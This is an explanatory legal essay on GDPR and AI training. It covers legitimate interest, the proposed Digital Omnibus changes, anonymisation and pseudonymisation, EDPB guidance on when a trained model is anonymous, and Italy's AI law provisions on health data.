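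OpenAI also argued that personal data "dematerialise" once text is split into tokens, the fragments on which a model trains. Whether that is right depends on whether the model can still yield information about identifiable people. If it is right, the model contains nothing to erase. Orofino, in *Il diritto all’oblio alla prova dell’intelligenza artificiale*, asks whether the right to be forgotten might develop into a right to "de-training", and whether erasure should apply only for the future or also retroactively. Retroactive erasure would protect people better, but it could force a developer to retrain a large model because of a few requests.

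Access is the hardest right to use for someone who isn't named in the data. The developer can search the forum data for the woman's username. To find the brother, it would need to know which post is about him, and Article 11 GDPR does not require a controller to collect extra information just to identify someone. He could supply the details himself, but he would have to find the post first.

### Who thinks legitimate interest is enough

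Guido Scorza, who sat on the Garante's board when it fined OpenAI, sees legitimate interest as the least imperfect basis for training. Developers can't practically get consent for most scraped data, and a contract covers only customers, while legitimate interest at least requires a balancing test and gives people a right to object. Even so, the Garante considered it insufficient for GEDI's newspaper archive.

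AI companies have a good commercial reason to support legitimate interest as a legal basis, because it lets them train without asking each person for consent first. OpenAI claimed it for both public web data and users' conversations, and defended this by citing safeguards such as excluding websites with large amounts of personal data.

The privacy organisation noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, denies that legitimate interest is a sufficient basis for training AI. The social network X had introduced a default setting that let it use the data of more than 60 million people in Europe for AI. In a complaint, noyb argued that X had no legitimate interest that could override theirs. It also objected that X had not specified what its AI systems were for. The second objection is easier to win under the EDPB's test, because a company that can't state its purpose will struggle to show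 that it needs the data.

The EDPB's position lies between these views. It accepts legitimate interest as a basis in principle, but the outcome depends on the facts of each case. This seems the best reading of the current law, because Article 6 contains no rule that training can never pass the balancing test, which an outright ban would need, and a general permission would make the test pointless.

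Three searches found no statement by Bolognini on whether legitimate interest suffices for AI training. In 2019 he emphasized balancing data protection against the freedom to do business, which would fit Scorza's view but doesn't show that he shares it.

### The Digital Omnibus clause

EU governments want to settle part of this dispute by legislation. Their October 2026 position, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), would add an Article 88*bis* to the GDPR. According to KIberblick's summary, the article would let companies process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f), without consent. It builds on Article 88c of the Commission's proposal.

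Two days after the agreement, noyb's *AI* (2026) called the clause "digital expropriation". The organisation believes companies could automatically claim an overriding interest whenever they use data in the context of AI, even data that people entered decades ago. The Council added references to the right to object and to controllers' general duty to put compliance measures in place, but noyb replies that both already apply.

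The clause can be read more mildly because it refers to Article 6(1)(f), which includes the balancing test. It may only confirm that AI training can be a legitimate interest, leaving the developer to show necessity and a fair balance. The careless developer in the forum example would then still lose, whereas on noyb's reading it might win unless an individual objected successfully. Lawmakers could prevent years of litigation by stating whether the balancing test still applies in full.

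The clause is not yet law. Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027, according to KIberblick, and must then negotiate with the Council and the Commission. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reported in early October that the camps in Parliament still disagreed widely. Until the three institutions agree, a developer that relies on legitimate interest must pass the existing test.

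## Anonymisation, pseudonymisation and whether a model contains personal data

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so a developer that can show that its data or model is anonymous does not need legitimate interest or any other legal basis. Bolognini wrote about the boundary between personal and anonymous data before the GDPR took effect. In *Pseudonymization and impacts of Big (personal/anonymous) Data processing*, an article in *Computer Law & Security Review*, Bolognini and Bistolfi (2017) considered pseudonymisation and large datasets during the move from the EU's 1995 data protection directive to the GDPR.

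As the bracketed words in their title suggest, large datasets often mix personal and anonymous data, and someone may be able to link the supposedly anonymous part back to a person. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, which the board adopted as a consultation draft on 7 July 2026, gives the example of an app company that deletes its users' names from their location histories. If one user spends every weekday night in the same residential building and every working day in the same office, the history still shows where that person lives and works.

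Pseudonymisation, which has a more modest aim than anonymisation, can reduce the risks to people and help controllers meet their obligations (Recital 28 GDPR). An analyst can follow a patient's treatment for ten years without learning her name, and anyone who steals the analyst's file without the key that links records to names learns less. The controller that keeps the key still holds personal data and must comply with the GDPR.

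Under the EDPB's draft, a dataset is anonymous as a whole only if the likelihood of re-identification is insignificant for every person in it. Otherwise, the holder must treat the entire dataset as containing personal data, unless it handles the personal and anonymous parts separately.

### What different people can learn from the same records

Suppose a hospital replaces its patients' names with codes and keeps the list that links the two. It sends these four records to a research institute:

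| Code | Sex | Year of birth | Area | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | F | 1951 | North | Diabetes |
| P2 | F | 1984 | North | Asthma |
| P3 | M | 1984 | North | Depression |
| P4 | M | 1984 | North | Depression |

The hospital can look up all four names. The institute can study how diagnoses vary with age and sex, but it doesn't know who the patients are.

Suppose an employer gets hold of the table. He knows that a man on his staff was born in 1984, lives in the north of the city and took part in the study. P3 and P4 both fit, so the employer can't tell which record is the man's, but he still learns the diagnosis because it is the same in both. Deleting the codes would not have protected the man, since the employer didn't need them.

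Whether the institute holds personal data depends on whether it could realistically identify the patients. According to the EDPB's summary of EU Court of Justice case law, the likelihood of identification must be insignificant in practice for data to be anonymous, though it need not be zero. A method of identification might not count if it is impossible, illegal, or takes a disproportionate amount of time, money or work.

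Three judgments show how the court applies this:

- *Breyer* (2016) concerned the internet addresses that websites record when people visit them. The court took into account extra information that a website operator could obtain from others through legal channels.
- *OC v Commission* (2024) concerned a press release that did not name the person it described. Because press releases are meant for journalists, the court considered what an investigative journalist could find out.
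- *EDPS v SRB* (2025) concerned coded comments that the SRB, the EU body that deals with failing banks, had passed to an outside firm. The court accepted that information can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. The SRB still had to tell people who would receive their comments, because that duty arose on collection, when the data were personal for the SRB.

The law firm Sidley calls this a "relative" approach to identifiability in *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). Under this approach, the four records can be anonymous for the institute even though the hospital keeps the list of names. By analogy with *SRB*, the hospital must still mention the institute when it tells patients who will receive their data.

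The answer changes if the institute works on the hospital's instructions. The institute is then a processor, and the records are personal data for it because they are for the hospital. It also changes if the institute is reasonably likely to pass the table to somebody like the employer. According to the EDPB, the table is then personal data both for the recipient and, indirectly, for the institute.

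A contractual promise not to identify anyone helps, but the EDPB does not treat it as equivalent to a legal prohibition, because the parties can change or ignore it. The institute also cannot rely on its own lack of expertise if it could easily hire a specialist.

The relative approach fits the facts better than a rule that coded data are always personal, but it makes anonymity harder to check. The hospital has to know what other people know, and the EDPB admits that the hospital may wrongly conclude that data are anonymous because it has overlooked someone's means of identification. Whether data are anonymous can also change over time. The board expects AI agents to cut the time and cost of re-identification and recommends periodic reassessment.

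### When a model is anonymous

In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. Although a trained language model has no table in which to look up a patient, information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in its parameters, and someone may be able to extract it.

Some models cannot be anonymous because their purpose is to supply personal data. The EDPB's examples are a model tuned on recordings of someone's voice to imitate it, and a model designed to use its training data to answer questions about specific people.

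For other models, the EDPB asks how likely it is that someone could:

1. extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model; or
2. obtain such data by querying the model, whether or not they intend to.

Both likelihoods must be insignificant for every data subject, taking into account all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. If a user types the first line of the man's forum post and the model continues by mentioning his brother's depression, that counts against the model being anonymous, even if the user only wanted help with writing.

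A filter that blocks this answer reduces the second risk but may do nothing about the first. Anyone allowed to download the model can run it without the filter and examine its parameters. Authorities may therefore expect more testing of a public model than of one that only a company's employees can access.

The developer has to support a claim of anonymity with evidence, and the EDPB suggests what authorities should look for:

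- **Data.** How the developer chose its sources, whether it considered anonymous or pseudonymised data, and how it filtered out irrelevant personal data before training.
- **Training.** Whether it used methods that discourage memorisation. One is differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that no single person's data has much effect on the result.
- **Checks.** Whether internal or external auditors reviewed the design, and whether the developer carried it out as planned.
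- **Attacks.** Who tested the model, how, and with what results. Tests might try to make it repeat training text, reconstruct training data, or reveal whether a particular person's data were in the training set.
- **Records.** Any impact assessment, advice from the data protection officer, the ratio of training data to parameters, and what the developer told customers about remaining risks.

None of these items is conclusive. A model that withstands known attacks may still be vulnerable to others. An authority may find a breach of the accountability principle if it cannot confirm from the evidence that the developer took effective measures.

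This test is hard for a general chatbot to pass. If the chatbot can correctly describe a living politician's career from its training data alone, it would seem to fail the second part. A model that estimates the length of a hospital stay from a few measurements is more likely to pass, because it has less opportunity to memorise details about anyone and doesn't need to produce text about individuals.

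In federated learning, several hospitals train a shared model by exchanging updates to it, while each keeps its own records. Intesa Sanpaolo Innovation Center's *La governance dell'AI*, a slide presentation, warns that researchers have reconstructed training data from such updates in laboratory settings. It describes the risk as low but not zero, and suggests an impact assessment, an agreement among the participants and prior consultation with the Garante. The EDPB requires the risk to be insignificant, so a low risk may still be too high.

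### The EDPB's three criteria

In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB relied on its predecessor's 2014 criteria, which test whether someone can single out a person in a dataset, link records about them or infer information about them. The EDPB's new draft guidelines revise these criteria for both datasets and models. According to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), the consultation ran until 30 October.

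The first criterion, No Record Isolation, requires that the data contain no unique combination of attributes relating to one individual. The hospital's table fails even without the codes, because each of the two women has a unique combination of sex and year of birth.

No Linkage concerns whether records can be matched with information held elsewhere. The hospital's table is vulnerable because other databases also record sex, year of birth and area. Answers to an opinion poll are more likely to pass if they include no demographic details and nobody has recorded the same opinions elsewhere.

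No Inference requires that nobody can draw a "specific and meaningful" inference from the data. An inference is specific if it concerns one identified or identifiable person. To be meaningful, it must be liable to affect that person's rights or interests, depend on the data under examination, and reveal more than general knowledge or information about the wider population would. The employer's conclusion about his employee's depression is both specific and meaningful.

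Totals can fail to anonymise data too. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company publishes that its engineers earn €550,000 a year between them. An internal report shows that there are six engineers, and that the five in one team earn €480,000 together. Anyone who has both figures can work out that the sixth earns €70,000.

To check whether an inference depends on someone's data, the holder can remove that person's data and see whether the inference still works. In the EDPB's notation, the holder compares *A(D)* with *A(D′)*, where *A* is the anonymisation process, *D* is the original data and *D′* is the same data without that person. Without the sixth engineer, the published total would be €480,000 and nobody could calculate her salary from it, so the inference depends on her data. If a health study shows that diabetes is common among older people, removing one patient makes almost no difference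 to the result. Someone may use the study to guess that she has diabetes, but the guess is based on the pattern across the population.

This distinction also separates a model from its answers. Suppose a user describes a man who hasn't left his room since March, and a chatbot suggests that he may be depressed. If the user has identified him, the answer is personal data about him. But the chatbot may have relied only on general knowledge about depression, so the answer doesn't show that the model contains his data. It would be different if the chatbot gave a diagnosis it could only have learned from his brother's post.

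For a large model, producing *A(D′)* could require retraining it without one person's data, which would be expensive. The EDPB also lets the holder trace how an inference arises or, if neither method is possible, argue that general knowledge would have been enough to make the inference. Differential privacy limits in advance how much the versions trained with and without that person's data can differ.

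Data that pass all three criteria are safely anonymous. Data that fail one may still be anonymous, but the holder has to examine whether the failure would let anyone identify a person. The holder can begin with a simplified test that ignores differences between recipients, and then consider what each recipient could do. The simplified test is stricter than the law, so failing it does not prove the data are personal.

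### Patient data in Italy

In the Italian chapter of Chambers' 2026 guide, Bolognini's firm advises that life sciences and medical technology companies can treat patient data as anonymous only if the data are "irreversibly non-identifiable", considering all means reasonably likely to be used to identify someone. The firm warns that clinical datasets are rich and easy to link, that the Garante is consistently strict, and that removing names or applying standard pseudonymisation is not enough. Bolognini himself has not signed the chapter.

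"Irreversibly" sounds stricter than the EDPB's requirement of an insignificant likelihood, although the reference to reasonable means brings the two closer. The bigger difference is that the chapter says pseudonymised data remain personal, without discussing whether they might be anonymous for an institute that receives them without the key. After *SRB*, that is too broad as a statement of law, but it is still sensible advice for a company that would have to defend its position before the Garante, particularly if it plans to share the data again.

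A company that cannot anonymise the data will most often rely on the Article 9 exception for scientific research, with safeguards. The chapter also draws on a code of conduct for software developers that the Garante approved in October 2024. A supplier that maintains a hospital's software is usually a processor, so its contract with the hospital should clearly cover any anonymisation of patient data for the supplier's own product development.

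The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation on access to electronic health records, will give companies another route by letting them apply for permits to use health data for purposes including AI training. According to Chambers, this part of the regulation applies from 26 March 2029, and companies will typically access the data in secure environments.

### The Italian law on anonymising health data

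Anonymising personal data is itself processing, so a hospital that anonymises its records needs a legal basis and, for health data, an Article 9 exception. The EDPB presumes that the legal basis and exception for the original processing also cover anonymisation if it is part of the same activity and serves the same purposes. A hospital that collected data for treatment and wants to anonymise them for an AI project may not be able to rely on that presumption.

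Article 8(3) of Italy's AI law, Law 132/2025, "always" permits the processing of personal data, including health data, to anonymise or pseudonymise them or to produce synthetic data (Gazzetta Ufficiale, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, 2025). The controller must first inform the data subject under Article 13 GDPR.

The permission covers the research described in Article 8(1), which aims to build AI systems for purposes such as diagnosis, treatment, drug development and public health. As Intesa Sanpaolo Innovation Center explains, it also covers the planning, management, control and evaluation of health care, which the law identifies only by a cross-reference. A separate sentence of Article 8(3) extends the permission to research on athletes' movements and performance.

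Article 8 is less clear about who can use the permission. Article 8(1) covers non-profit bodies, research hospitals, and private health companies that join research projects with them. Article 8(2), which allows these bodies to reuse data without direct identifiers, expressly refers back to that list. Article 8(3) refers only to the "fields" in Article 8(1). A company working alone could argue that the omission was deliberate and that it may anonymise data too. The Garante could reply that the "fields" include the kinds of project described in Article 8(1).

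The duty to inform patients may also be hard to meet. Article 8(2) accepts a general notice on the controller's website, but Article 8(3) doesn't mention one, and a hospital may have lost touch with people it treated ten years ago. AGENAS, the national agency for regional health services, may, but need not, issue guidelines on anonymisation after consulting the Garante.

Article 8(3) permits a hospital to try to anonymise data but does not guarantee that it will succeed. If the hospital produces the table of four patients, it still holds personal data, because it has the list of names. Using those data to build an AI system is a further step. A project that relies on Article 8(1) or 8(2) for that step must notify the Garante and wait 30 days, during which the Garante can block it.

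Two searches found no comment by Bolognini on Article 8(3), and there is no evidence that his work influenced it.

### The proposal to redefine personal data

The Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, would write the relative approach into the GDPR's definition of personal data. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use, which is close to *SRB*. The proposal adds that the information would not become personal for that organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the person.

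The proposal has not become law, so the existing definition and the court's case law continue to apply.

*Anonymisation After SRB*, a July 2026 commentary, welcomes the EDPB's attention to context but considers its framework too burdensome to simplify the law significantly. The hospital example supports part of that complaint, since even with four records the institute must consider who else might see them and what those people know. The Commission's wording would spare the institute some of that work. But if the institute then passed the table to the employer, only the employer would clearly be handling personal data, and by then he would already know about the man's depression.
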